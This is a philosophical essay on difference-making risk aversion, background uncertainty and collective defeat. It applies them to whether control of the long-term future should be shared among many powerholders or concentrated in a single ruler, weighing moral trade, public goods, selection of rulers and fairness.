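Difference-making agents don't choose options that are certain to turn out worse, because an option that beats another in every state still does so after the agent subtracts the default. They also respect dominance among the differences themselves. The dispute is over whether it matters which state a benefit arrives in when the overall chances of each total stay the same. Greaves and colleagues think it can't matter to someone who cares only about how good the world is, and it is hard to see how it could.

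### When everyone plays safe

The second argument concerns groups. Rio and Renzo can each choose Safe, which saves two lives but does a small harm equivalent to losing x lives, or Risky, which saves either four lives or none with equal probability. Their risks are opposed, so if both choose Risky, one saves four lives and the other saves none. If x is small enough, each prefers Safe, and together they save the equivalent of 4 − 2x lives, which is fewer than the 4 they would have saved if both had chosen Risky.

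The loss can be large. With r(p) = p², each values Risky at 0.25 × 4 = 1, so each chooses Safe for any x below 1. At x = 0.9, they together do 2.2 lives' worth of good when they could have been certain of 4.

Greaves and colleagues call this collective defeat of goodness. In the strong form, the agents agree about the probabilities, but every equilibrium (a combination of choices in which no agent would want to change only their own) is certain to be worse than some other combination. They argue that truly benevolent preferences can't lead to this, so difference-making risk aversion isn't truly benevolent.

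Benevolent people can fail to coordinate in other ways. Two friends may miss each other at lunch because each is wrong about where the other will go, or meet at the pizza place when both would have preferred curry. People who disagree about the probabilities can also reach a result that is worse for everyone. The definition of strong defeat excludes these cases. If agents rank every combination of choices the same way, the top-ranked combination is always an equilibrium, because nobody can improve on it by changing their own choice. Greaves and colleagues prove this for expected utility maximisers who share utilities and probabilities.

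Their argument has an awkward exception, because two people who care only about total good, but differ in how risk-averse they are about it, can also suffer strong collective defeat. Either at least one of them isn't truly benevolent, or the definition needs a further exclusion. In a talk also called *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves calls the premise about benevolence the "thorny" one and notes that no individual can make both agents act differently. The dominance argument avoids this problem because it involves only one agent.

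Collective defeat is still a serious problem for anyone who thinks that many civilisations face the same choice. Suppose 1,000 civilisations are too far apart to affect one another. Each has pluralism as its default and could switch to concentrated control on the terms of the running example, with results independent of the others'. If each is averse to risk in the difference it makes, with r(p) = p², each scores the switch at −0.26 and keeps pluralism, for a combined value of 300.

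If they had all switched, their combined value would have averaged 400, with a standard deviation of about 23. The chance of a total below 300 would have been about one in 100,000, which falls just short of strong defeat because strong defeat requires certainty. By not switching, they give up value equal to about 100 best local futures on average so that each can be sure it hasn't made its own region worse.

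Civilisations with ordinary risk aversion about the total might make the same mistake or avoid it. If 999 others have kept pluralism and nothing else is uncertain, the last one faces a known background and also keeps pluralism. If the others have all switched to concentrated control, their uncertain results make the background vary widely. Concentrated control is then worth about 0.39 to the last civilisation, compared with 0.3 for pluralism, so it switches too. Universal pluralism and universal concentrated control are therefore both equilibria, as pizza and curry were for the two friends. A civilisation averse to making things worse itself keeps pluralism even when all the others have switched.

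In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues that agents should follow whichever rule they would most like everyone to follow. Over a long enough series of independent choices, all but extraordinarily risk-averse agents would like everyone to maximise expected value. On this view, each of the 1,000 civilisations should switch, even though it can't influence the others. An individual agent might reasonably ask why they should be bound by a rule that nobody else is following. Zhao replies that refusing to follow it would be making an unjustified exception for themselves.

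A person can face a version of the problem alone. Stefánsson (2020), in *The Tragedy of the Risk Averse*, shows that someone who would like to accept a bundle of favourable gambles, but not any single one of them, can end up in a noncooperative game with their own earlier and later selves.

Zhao notes that all of this depends on the results being independent. If rulers everywhere tend to succeed or fail together, as in the earlier example of shared uncertainty, universal pluralism avoids a real danger of a much worse total.

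This escape is only partial under evidential decision theory. Background value cancels out of the difference one makes only if one's choice isn't evidence about it. To an evidentialist, the results of similar agents' choices elsewhere are part of that difference, so Wilkinson's argument applies again. If pluralism is the default everywhere and results are independent, an evidentialist with r(p) = p² switches to concentrated control at about 17 civilisations, the same threshold as before.

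### Wanting the world to go well, or wanting to have helped

Greaves and colleagues define pure benevolence as preferring one thing to another exactly when, and because, it is better. Two benevolent people with the same view of what is good therefore share an aim. People who want to make a difference have different aims, because each wants the difference to be their own.

An extreme case is Jacinta, who jumps into a pond to save a drowning child before Abdullah can, although he is better placed to do it. A group that wants to steer humanity's future itself, whether or not others would do it better, resembles her. The definition used here avoids that fault because it compares whole outcomes, and the outcome is worse if Jacinta jumps in. It does have a milder fault. If Jon only wants to make a large difference, he should hope for a severe landslide, in which he saves six people and 14 die,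 rather than a mild one, in which he saves two and one dies. But Jon can't choose how bad the landslide is, so this preference does no harm. Combining the desire to make a difference with risk aversion is worse because it changes what people do.

Greaves and colleagues suspect that people in these cases really want a meaningful life. A donor whose money turns out to have achieved nothing may feel that the sacrifice was wasted, however well the world is doing. They find this desire understandable and don't claim that acting on it is always wrong. But they object that the meaning was supposed to come from benevolence. Someone who learns that their caution works against the good, and stays cautious in order to have lived a benevolent life, has settled for what they call a "semi-egoistic halfway house". This objection is strong against anyone who supports pluralism because they want the long-term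 future to go well, but weaker against someone who never claimed that benevolence was their only motive.

### The arrangement that was coming anyway

Difference-making risk aversion supports pluralism only in some circumstances, even for people who accept it. Suppose concentrated control is the default in the running example. With probability 0.6 the ruler would have been good, and switching to pluralism loses 0.7. With probability 0.4 switching gains 0.8. With r(p) = p², the switch scores −0.7 + 0.16 × 1.5 = −0.46. An agent who would keep pluralism if it were the default therefore also keeps concentrated control when that is the default.

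In this example even a risk-neutral agent would keep concentrated control, since it is better on average. The bias toward the default is easier to see if we vary the value of pluralism. An agent averse to making things worse itself gives up pluralism as the default only if pluralism is worth less than 0.04, and switches to it from concentrated control only if it is worth more than 0.76. Between those values, the agent keeps whichever is the default. At 0.5, for example, pluralism has the higher expected value and dominates concentrated control with a Laplace background of scale 10, but the agent still won't switch to it if concentrated control is the default.

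So people with identical values and beliefs can end up on opposite sides. A member of a small group that could seize power refuses to take part, because control would stay shared if the group did nothing. A regulator who could stop a takeover already under way lets it happen, because it might have gone well. If the default is uncertain, the agent may refuse to act at all. Suppose that doing nothing leaves an even chance of pluralism or concentrated control, independent of how a ruler would turn out. Securing pluralism then scores −0.325 and securing concentrated control scores −0.225. Both are worse than doing nothing, so the agent would decline to guarantee either one even if it required no sacrifice.

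(A default whose value is known would favour pluralism. If humanity would otherwise go extinct, for instance, pluralism scores 0.3 and concentrated control 0.04.)

Having little influence makes the bias stronger. Suppose concentrated control is the default, and a campaigner could replace it with an excellent form of pluralism worth 0.9 for sure. With full control over the outcome, the campaigner scores the switch at +0.14 and makes it. With a one-in-a-million chance of being decisive, the score is negative and they stay at home. For such small probabilities, r(p) = p² roughly doubles the weight on a loss, but shrinks the weight on a gain to almost nothing. Earlier we saw that low influence doesn't change which option dominates. It can completely change what this agent does. (If the caution comes from a concave utility function instead, low influence doesn't affect whether the score is positive.)

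St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, objects that the problem extends to almost any action. Suppose a tornado will strike in one of two equally likely states of the world if you do nothing, and in the other if you act. The chance of a tornado is the same either way. But acting makes things worse in one state and better in the other, so an agent who is risk-averse about the difference they make prefers to do nothing.

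Choices about the long-term future would reshuffle far more than just tornadoes. Suppose society could move from one form of pluralism to another, and the values of the future under the two forms are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. With r(p) = p², the agent would accept the reform only if it raised the average value by at least about 0.40. The agent would therefore reject a reform that raised the average by 0.3, even if the spread of outcomes stayed the same. These chaotic effects don't cancel as background value does, because they depend on the choice.

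The definition also depends on facts that may not exist. To say how much difference a switch to pluralism made, we have to know how a ruler who never took power would have used that power. Greaves and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that "doing nothing" is clear enough to serve as a baseline, but note that if it isn't, that is another reason to reject the attitude.

### Reasons to care about one's own difference

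One defence of difference-making is practical. Caution about one's own contribution might be the best available way to pursue the total good, because people usually know more about what their actions will change than about how much good the universe contains. A donor can estimate how many lives bed nets will save, but has no idea how much good there will be in total afterwards. Similarly, parents may do more good by concentrating on their own children than by trying to help all children equally, because they know what their own children need.

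This defence is weakest for the choice of controllers. Nobody has run anything like a field trial of concentrated control, and the difference it makes depends on how two possible governments would behave over billions of years. The method also needs a safeguard against choosing dominated options. Checking that the cautious option has a better worst case than the gamble isn't enough, even if the background is independent. Pluralism passes that test, with a worst case of 0.3 against −0.5, but a wide Laplace background still makes it dominated by the gamble. A safeguard that worked would have to take the background into account, and if the background were wide enough, it would favour concentrated control. So this defence doesn't allow difference-making caution to escape the dominance theorems.

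A second kind of defence is that making a difference is valuable in itself. People apply this standard to others as well as themselves, so it needn't reflect a self-centred desire for a meaningful life. If a philanthropist moved millions of dollars from malnourished children to farmed insects because the insects are extremely numerous and have a 1% chance of being sentient, critics might well object that the money has almost certainly achieved nothing. They could object without caring whether the philanthropist's own life has meaning. It would likewise be a tragedy for everyone if humanity spent all its resources on a danger that was never real.

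This idea suits pluralism better when applied to humanity as a whole than when applied to an individual. The natural baseline for what humanity contributes is a universe without humanity's future. Background value still cancels in the comparison, which leaves only local value. The agent with r(p) = p² therefore prefers pluralism, whichever arrangement would otherwise have come about.

But collective defeat recurs at the level of civilisations if each is averse to making things worse itself. Greaves and colleagues observe that Rio and Renzo could avoid defeat if they were averse to risk in the difference they make together, but then ask why the group should include only the two of them. The same question applies to humanity. If the group grows to include every agent in the universe, the agent's concern is again close to ordinary benevolence, and uncertainty about what other civilisations achieve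 matters again.

Ideas about responsibility might also justify the attitude. Many people think killing someone is worse than letting them die, and they blame a drunk driver who hits a child more than an equally drunk driver who gets home safely. If it matters morally which harms one causes, it makes sense to be especially careful about causing them. On this view, the background doesn't matter, since nobody here causes what happens in distant galaxies. The view can provide a strong reason not to install a ruler, but it provides little reason to remove one, and someone who blocks a takeover that would have gone well is responsible for that loss. A defender of the view also has to explain why Jacinta shouldn't push ahead of Abdullah to cause the rescue herself. They could say it matters that someone makes the difference, but not who.

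The last defence is that improvement itself is valuable. Many people think a life that starts badly and gets steadily better is better than one with the same total happiness that starts well and declines. If the same is true of worlds, a benevolent agent has reason to care about changes as well as totals. The baseline here is the past instead of the default, which would remove the bias towards whatever was going to happen anyway. However, improvements in other civilisations would be valuable too, and we are just as uncertain about those. An agent who counts them all again faces uncertain background value, and one who counts only improvements here needs some other reason for leaving the rest out.

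### Versions without a bias towards the default

St Jules is quite sympathetic to difference-making risk aversion, but as a consequentialist finds it hard to justify giving one option special status. The essay proposes several repairs. Most still ignore the background, but they usually favour concentrated control in the running example.

The simplest approach is to measure the difference in both directions, by scoring the switch from the default to the new option and subtracting the score for switching back. With r(p) = p², concentrated control gets −0.26 − (−0.46) = +0.20, so the agent chooses it whichever arrangement is the default. The result is exactly twice the difference in expected value. This is because scoring a gamble with r(p) = p² gives the average of the worse of two draws. Reversing gains and losses turns the worse draw into the better one, and the worse and better draws always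 add up to two ordinary draws. For this risk function, the two-way measure therefore removes risk aversion completely. Among risk functions of the form pᵏ, it favours pluralism in the running example only if k is above about 5, far outside the range that Buchak considers reasonable.

Another repair replaces the concave utility function with an S-shaped one, such as the arctangent, that gives less than proportional weight to both large gains and large losses. Concentrated control then scores 0.6 × arctan(0.7) − 0.4 × arctan(0.8), or about +0.10. The score is also positive for any other S-shaped function that treats gains and losses symmetrically, because the possible loss of 0.8 gets at most a seventh more weight than the possible gain of 0.7, while the gain is 50% more likely.

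This approach makes the agent less afraid of terrible rulers. Suppose concentrated control yields 1 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Its expected value is −4.1, but an agent using the arctangent still prefers it to a sure 0.3, because a catastrophic loss counts for little more than a moderate one. Someone who supports pluralism out of fear of tyranny would be unlikely to welcome this result.

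St Jules also suggests sorting each option's outcomes from worst to best and comparing the options rank by rank, instead of state by state. This makes the agent indifferent in the tornado example and ensures that they never choose a dominated option. But if the outcomes are totals, background value matters again, as St Jules acknowledges. With a wide enough Laplace background, concentrated control has the better outcome at every rank, so the agent picks it. Leaving out unaffected beings before sorting removes the background, but the agent can then choose an option whose total is dominated. In the running example, this version also leaves the bias towards the default unchanged, because pluralism has only one local outcome and sorting therefore has no effect.

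The remaining proposals change the default. One compares every option with a random choice among those available. With two options, this gives the same figures as the uncertain default above, −0.225 for concentrated control and −0.325 for pluralism, so concentrated control scores higher. Another treats each option as the default in turn and adds up the scores. Concentrated control again scores higher, with −0.26 against −0.46 for pluralism.

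Adding up scores has the strange consequence that the ranking can depend on options nobody wants. Suppose extinction, worth 0, is also available. Concentrated control scores 0.04 against it and pluralism scores 0.3. The totals are now −0.22 for concentrated control and −0.16 for pluralism, so pluralism wins, although extinction comes last by a wide margin. St Jules accepts that most of these views make the comparison between two options depend on what else is available, and doesn't find this troubling when there is a good enough explanation, but it is hard to think of one here.

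An agent might try to avoid this by comparing options only in pairs, with no fixed default. Greaves and colleagues warn that this leads to cycles. Suppose three options yield (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) across three equally likely states. All three offer the same chances of the same values. With the arctangent, the agent prefers the second option to the first, because it is better by 1 in two states and worse by 2 in the other. For the same reason, they prefer the third to the second and the first to the third.

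| Version | Does background value affect the choice? | Choice in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed default | No | Whichever arrangement is the default |
| Two-way measure, r(p) = p² | No | Concentrated control |
| S-shaped utility | No | Concentrated control |
| Sorting totals | Yes | Concentrated control, if the background is wide enough |
| Sorting local values only | No | Whichever arrangement is the default |
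| Random option as default | No | Concentrated control |
| Each option as default in turn | No | Concentrated control, or pluralism if extinction is also an option |

Some of these repairs can even make an agent more willing to gamble than a risk-neutral one. St Jules compares saving one life for certain with a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million, which saves the same number of lives in expectation. When the long shot is treated in turn as the default, choosing the sure thing carries a small risk of losing almost a million lives, and an agent with a concave utility function gives that risk great weight. The long shot then has the higher total score. Because every option can serve as the default, missing a great success counts as a loss just as causing a disaster does, so aversion to large losses can lead the agent to gamble.

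## Which reasons for sharing control survive?

Background uncertainty weakens a reason for sharing control only if the reason depends on a dislike of spread. If sharing control makes the future better on average, the dominance results favour pluralism instead, and a wide enough background makes it the right choice even for people who enjoy risk. The running example rules this out by stipulation, because it gives concentrated control the higher expected value. Anyone defending pluralism to a person who cares about total value should therefore ask whether that stipulation is realistic. (Risk aversion can still break near-ties, and people who are averse to making things worse themselves have reasons of another kind.)

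### Does a smaller group only widen the spread?

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that when few people hold power, they are less likely to include anyone with the correct moral views, so trade between groups is less likely to produce a mostly great future. In August 2025 a commenter on their essay, OscarD, replied that the conclusion was right but possibly for the wrong reason. A small random group is more likely to contain nobody with the correct view, but also more likely to contain an unusually high proportion of people who hold it. The average share of power held by people with the correct view stays the same, and only the variance changes.

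OscarD then offered a better reason for sharing control. If good people can trade with everyone else, a future where they hold 10% of power may be less than ten times as good as one where they hold 1%. If value rises less than proportionally with their share of power, extra variance in that share lowers the average value of the future. MacAskill replied that this was the intended argument.

Take the earlier case in which half of all people would use the future well, and suppose that value is the square root of the share of power in good hands. A single random controller still produces 1 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 0.5. A hundred random controllers have a share close to one half, and the square root of one half is about 0.71. Sharing control now raises the expected value by 0.2. If we treat the group's result as a sure 0.71, it dominates the single controller once a Laplace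 background has a scale of about 0.53 best local futures. (This and the other calculations below are illustrations.)

The square root here describes how power turns into value. A risk-averse utility function has the same shape, but it describes how much an agent cares about value that already exists. Uncertainty about distant galaxies doesn't change how bargains work among those who control our own future, so this reason for pluralism survives.

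The curve could also bend the other way if a few bad controllers can spoil what everyone else does. Value might then be closer to the square of the share in good hands. A hundred controllers would average about 0.25 and a single one still 0.5, so concentrated control would have the higher expected value. Moorhouse raised a related worry in reply to OscarD. On plausible views where additional good things matter less and less, additional bad things lose less of their importance, and the number of ways to produce bad things might also grow with the number of actors. Moorhouse also suggested, more tentatively, that extra trading partners could benefit people even if value is proportional to resources, because each person would have more chances to find a good deal.

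Small details can determine whether a safeguard raises the average value of the future or only narrows the spread of outcomes. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, MacAskill argues that any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian, but that all the members of a coalition are unlikely to do so. Suppose there are five democracies, each with an independent 20% chance of becoming authoritarian. If the value of the future is proportional to the number that survive, five are no better on average than one. But if a single survivor can stop the rest from imposing a dictatorship, the chance of failure drops from 20% to about 0.03%.

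### Rare people with the right values

Forethought's model of bodhisattvas, rivals and an easygoing majority takes the argument from trade to an extreme. The powerholders auction off the resources of space, and the majority bid up prices only in the Milky Way and nearby galaxies, so the two committed groups, the bodhisattvas and the rivals, can buy distant galaxies cheaply. One bodhisattva among a thousand easygoing powerholders can therefore secure almost everything.

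Let p be the proportion of people who are bodhisattvas, q the proportion who are rivals and N the number of powerholders. Each committed person is a bodhisattva with probability p/(p + q), so that is the expected share whenever there is at least one committed person. The overall expected share is

p/(p + q) × (1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ).

The middle column of the table uses a rate of one in 10,000 for both types. The last column treats the two rates as equal but unknown, with every order of magnitude between one in a million and one in four equally likely.

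| Powerholders | Expected share, both rates 1 in 10,000 | Expected share, rates unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Nothing in the middle column comes from caution. On the way up to the plateau, sharing control is the riskier option. A single ruler almost certainly achieves nothing on this measure. With a thousand powerholders, there is an 82% chance that none is committed either way, but a 9% chance that they include bodhisattvas and no rivals. Sharing control among a thousand dominates having a single ruler even without background uncertainty, because it is more likely to reach every level of value above zero.

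Without background uncertainty, a million powerholders don't quite dominate the single ruler, because the ruler has a one in 10,000 chance of achieving everything and the million have practically none. But a very small amount of background uncertainty is enough to make the million dominate. If we treat them as producing a sure 0.5, the background uncertainty needs a Laplace scale of about 0.054 times the value of the best local future.

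Once the expected share has plateaued, sharing control more widely does almost nothing except reduce risk. Moving from 100,000 powerholders to a million raises the expected share by about a billionth, while the standard deviation falls from about 0.11 to 0.04. A risk-averse person might value that narrower spread if only local value counted. With a Laplace background of scale 10, though, they would give up at most about 0.0007 of the best local future to replace the result of 100,000 powerholders with a sure 0.5. Background uncertainty therefore makes this reduction in risk nearly worthless, but it does not reduce the much larger benefit of sharing control among the first 100,000.

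The gains depend heavily on trade. If there were no auction, everyone received an equal share of space, and only the bodhisattvas' shares had value, the expected value would be one in 10,000 however many people held power. The gains also depend on rivals being rare. If one person in ten is a rival and one in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, the expected share levels off at about a thousandth once there are a few dozen powerholders.

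Nobody has measured how common bodhisattvas are, so Forethought estimates it by multiplying three rough guesses. Between 0.1% and 50% of people might be committed enough to spend most of their resources doing the most good as they see it. Of those, 10% to 50% might reflect in the right way, and 1% to 100% of the people who do might start from the right intuitions. That gives a range from one person in a million to one in four. Combining this model with others, Forethought puts the best number of powerholders at about 10,000 to 1,000,000, assuming that they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen living humans do.

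Forethought warns that these figures are very sensitive to the guesses behind them, and thinks the true optimum is probably higher because the models leave out unfairness and the bad character of many people who seize power. The calculation also assumes that, on the correct moral view, value is proportional to the quantity of resources. Forethought thinks diminishing returns would probably strengthen the case for diversity. But diminishing returns could also mean that one easygoing ruler could secure much of the available value by making a single galaxy pleasant.

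### Goods that many people value a little

Sharing control could raise the average even if saints are rare and rivals are common. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming, but want less than their own private projects. Suppose each person can spend one unit of resources on either a private project worth 1 to them or a shared good worth 0.001 to each person. Nobody acting alone will choose the shared good. But if 10,000 people agree to fund it together, each gets 10 instead of 1.

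A deal of this kind benefits everyone only if at least 1/m people join it. Forethought guesses that m lies between one in a million and 1, with every order of magnitude equally likely. On that assumption, 100 powerholders are enough in a third of cases, 1,000 in half and a million in all of them. A single ruler has no one to make a deal with, so they build the private project.

Each member of the group would still prefer to let the others pay, so the argument depends on a government or enforceable contracts. It also depends on the widely shared preference being a good one, because ten thousand people who all mildly wanted something worthless could fund it just as efficiently.

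### Better reflection

People who share control may also change one another's minds. A dictator surrounded by people who depend on them will rarely hear forceful objections, and a group of officials from one administration might not hear many more. Powerful equals who disagree can challenge each other. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from the first 10 to 100 powerholders, provided they talk to one another and not just to flatterers.

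Having more powerholders helps if a rare moral view contains an insight that others would accept once they heard it. Its supporters could develop the strongest version and argue for it. Forethought thinks this benefit runs out at around 10,000 powerholders, because in a group that large at least one person would probably ask AI systems to search every known moral view and invent new ones.

Philosophers have made similar arguments about ordinary societies. Nguyen and Bailey (2025), in an outline for *Moral Diversity and the Division of Moral Labor*, suggest that a society is more likely to reach the right answer if it has a mixture of moral temperaments, such as fierce campaigners for justice and kind, empathetic people. According to *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), they also argue that most people who explore unusual moral ideas will be mistaken, but a few will find real advances,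 as the first opponents of slavery did. This exploration raises the average only if society is better at adopting the good ideas than the bad ones. Otherwise, it just produces more variety.

### When more people means more danger

Some reasons that don't depend on risk aversion count against sharing control. Forethought adds a fourth type of person to its model, the destroyer, who would wreck the whole future if they could. A destroyer might start a wasteful race to grab space, or trigger a physical catastrophe that spreads across galaxies. Forethought guesses that between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million people are destroyers. On that assumption, it finds that adding powerholders helps only until there are about 10,000 of them.

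Suppose one in a million powerholders is a destroyer, the middle of that range, and that bodhisattvas and rivals are again one in 10,000 each. The expected share peaks at about 0.48 with roughly 27,000 powerholders. It falls to 0.18 with a million powerholders, because there is a 63% chance that at least one is a destroyer.

Forethought considers it unlikely that one person could do this much damage, because the others would probably see the danger and demand binding commitments before letting anyone leave the solar system. Sharing decisions also doesn't require giving every participant the means to act alone. For example, a million people can vote on how to use a weapon without each owning one. The destroyer model is therefore a strong argument against handing out dangerous technology, but a weaker one against pluralism.

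A single controller might avoid other dangers too. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists several. A sole AI developer would feel less pressure to neglect safety, a single dominant country would have no great power to fight, and fewer people would have access to biological weapons. The profile also argues that regulation and international agreements could reduce these dangers, and that the struggle to become the sole controller might make people more reckless. It leaves open whether concentrated power would reduce other risks from AI on balance. This is a disagreement about expected value, and uncertainty about value elsewhere in the universe doesn't help settle it.

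### Who ends up in power

Assuming that a randomly selected person would take control makes concentrated control look better than it should. 80,000 Hours points out that people willing to seize power may well have other bad traits, and that those who start with good intentions would have little reason to keep their promises once their position was secure. Davidson (2025) notes in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that humans in general fall far short of our moral standards, so even a randomly selected person would not set a high standard. A commenter on that piece adds that assuming a takeover has happened already implies that whoever carried it out has much worse values than average.

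Modest selection in favor of bad rulers is enough to reverse the running example. Suppose 60% of potential rulers would be good. If the bad ones are more than about 1.3 times as likely as the good ones to take power, the chance of a good ruler falls below 53% and pluralism has the higher expected value. If they are twice as likely, the chance falls to 43% and concentrated control is worth only 0.14 on average, compared with 0.3 for pluralism. A Laplace background with a scale of about 1.8 then makes pluralism dominant. In that case, the theorems used against the cautious case for sharing control imply that even a risk-seeking person should share it.

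Shared systems also select for ambition, since people who run for office are not a random sample of citizens. The comparison depends on how much worse the selection is when power goes to a few, and on how they get it. A coup probably selects for ambition more strongly than an emergency in which a reluctant official takes charge.

### Would a secure ruler improve?

There is a serious case that concentrated control would make rulers behave better. Rulers in the past had rivals who might kill them, depended on their subjects' labour, and received bad information from frightened advisers. Much of the suffering they caused came from fear, greed or incompetence. A ruler with a loyal and extremely capable AI would have none of these problems. Making everyone else rich would cost them almost nothing, so even a little goodwill would do a lot of good, and they would have centuries to hear criticism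 and reconsider their values. Dividing the same technology among rivals might preserve the competition that made earlier rulers cruel.

80,000 Hours accepts part of this. Leaders who were certain to stay in power would no longer need to torture dissidents or restrict speech to protect themselves, although spite and fanaticism could still lead them to do so. But that security wouldn't give them a reason to improve. Comfortable rulers can avoid hard moral questions indefinitely, and may never hear criticism if they don't ask for it.

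Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives further reasons for doubt. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is wrong. Great wealth also hasn't led people to give away most of what they have. Billionaires together hold about $16 trillion, which would earn around $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

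A ruler who gave 6% of the accessible universe to everyone else could make them all fabulously rich. But to someone who thinks value is proportional to resources, the other 94% would still matter enormously, and its value would depend on the ruler's own projects. The argument from security therefore supports the claim that life under a sole ruler could be pleasant much better than the claim that the ruler would come close to the best local future. People who care mainly about avoiding misery have more reason to find it persuasive.

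An individual might also want power because they trust their own values more than other people's. Forethought considers someone with a billionth of all power who expects almost nobody else to reach the same moral conclusions. Increasing their power a hundredfold might add, by their own values, a millionth of the value they could achieve with total control. If moral views tend to converge, this person can probably do better without seeking power. If the future would achieve 10% of its potential given survival, raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would add as much value, and Forethought thinks someone who devoted their life to raising that chance could do more than that. This argument is weaker for someone with a realistic chance of taking control, since they could multiply their power by far more than a hundred.

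### Fairness and legitimacy

Background uncertainty can't weaken reasons for sharing control that don't involve risk. Many people would object to giving one person permanent control over everyone else even if they knew that person would govern perfectly. 80,000 Hours puts some weight on the common-sense view that handing the future to a few people is clearly wrong, and notes that on some philosophical views justice and a say in political decisions are valuable in themselves. Forethought treats the unfairness of extreme concentration of power and the illegitimacy of coups as reasons that its models leave out.

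Fairness also requires wider sharing of control than the models do. Ten thousand powerholders would include about one in every 800,000 people alive today, and a million would include about one in 8,000. An oligarchy of either size could capture nearly all the benefits of moral trade while excluding almost everyone. A lottery that gave everyone an equal chance of becoming sole ruler would be fair in one sense, but it would concentrate control completely. Someone who objects to the lottery must care about people having an actual say, not just an equal chance of one.

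If fairness is one more good to add to the total, the stakes of the long-term future will probably far outweigh it, as we saw earlier. It is a more robust reason for sharing control if it limits what people may do. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* holds that it would be morally wrong for a few people to settle the long-term future by themselves, but accepts that, in an emergency, whoever is in a position to prevent a catastrophe may have to act. On this view, a small group could hold power for a time, but would have to use it to return the larger decisions to everyone else.

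A limit of this kind forbids a group from seizing permanent control, even if its members are confident they would rule well. It gives less guidance to an outsider who must choose between two groups trying to seize power, or who could prevent a coup only by acting illegitimately. In those cases the outsider has to compare the likely results, and the character of the people involved matters more than their number.
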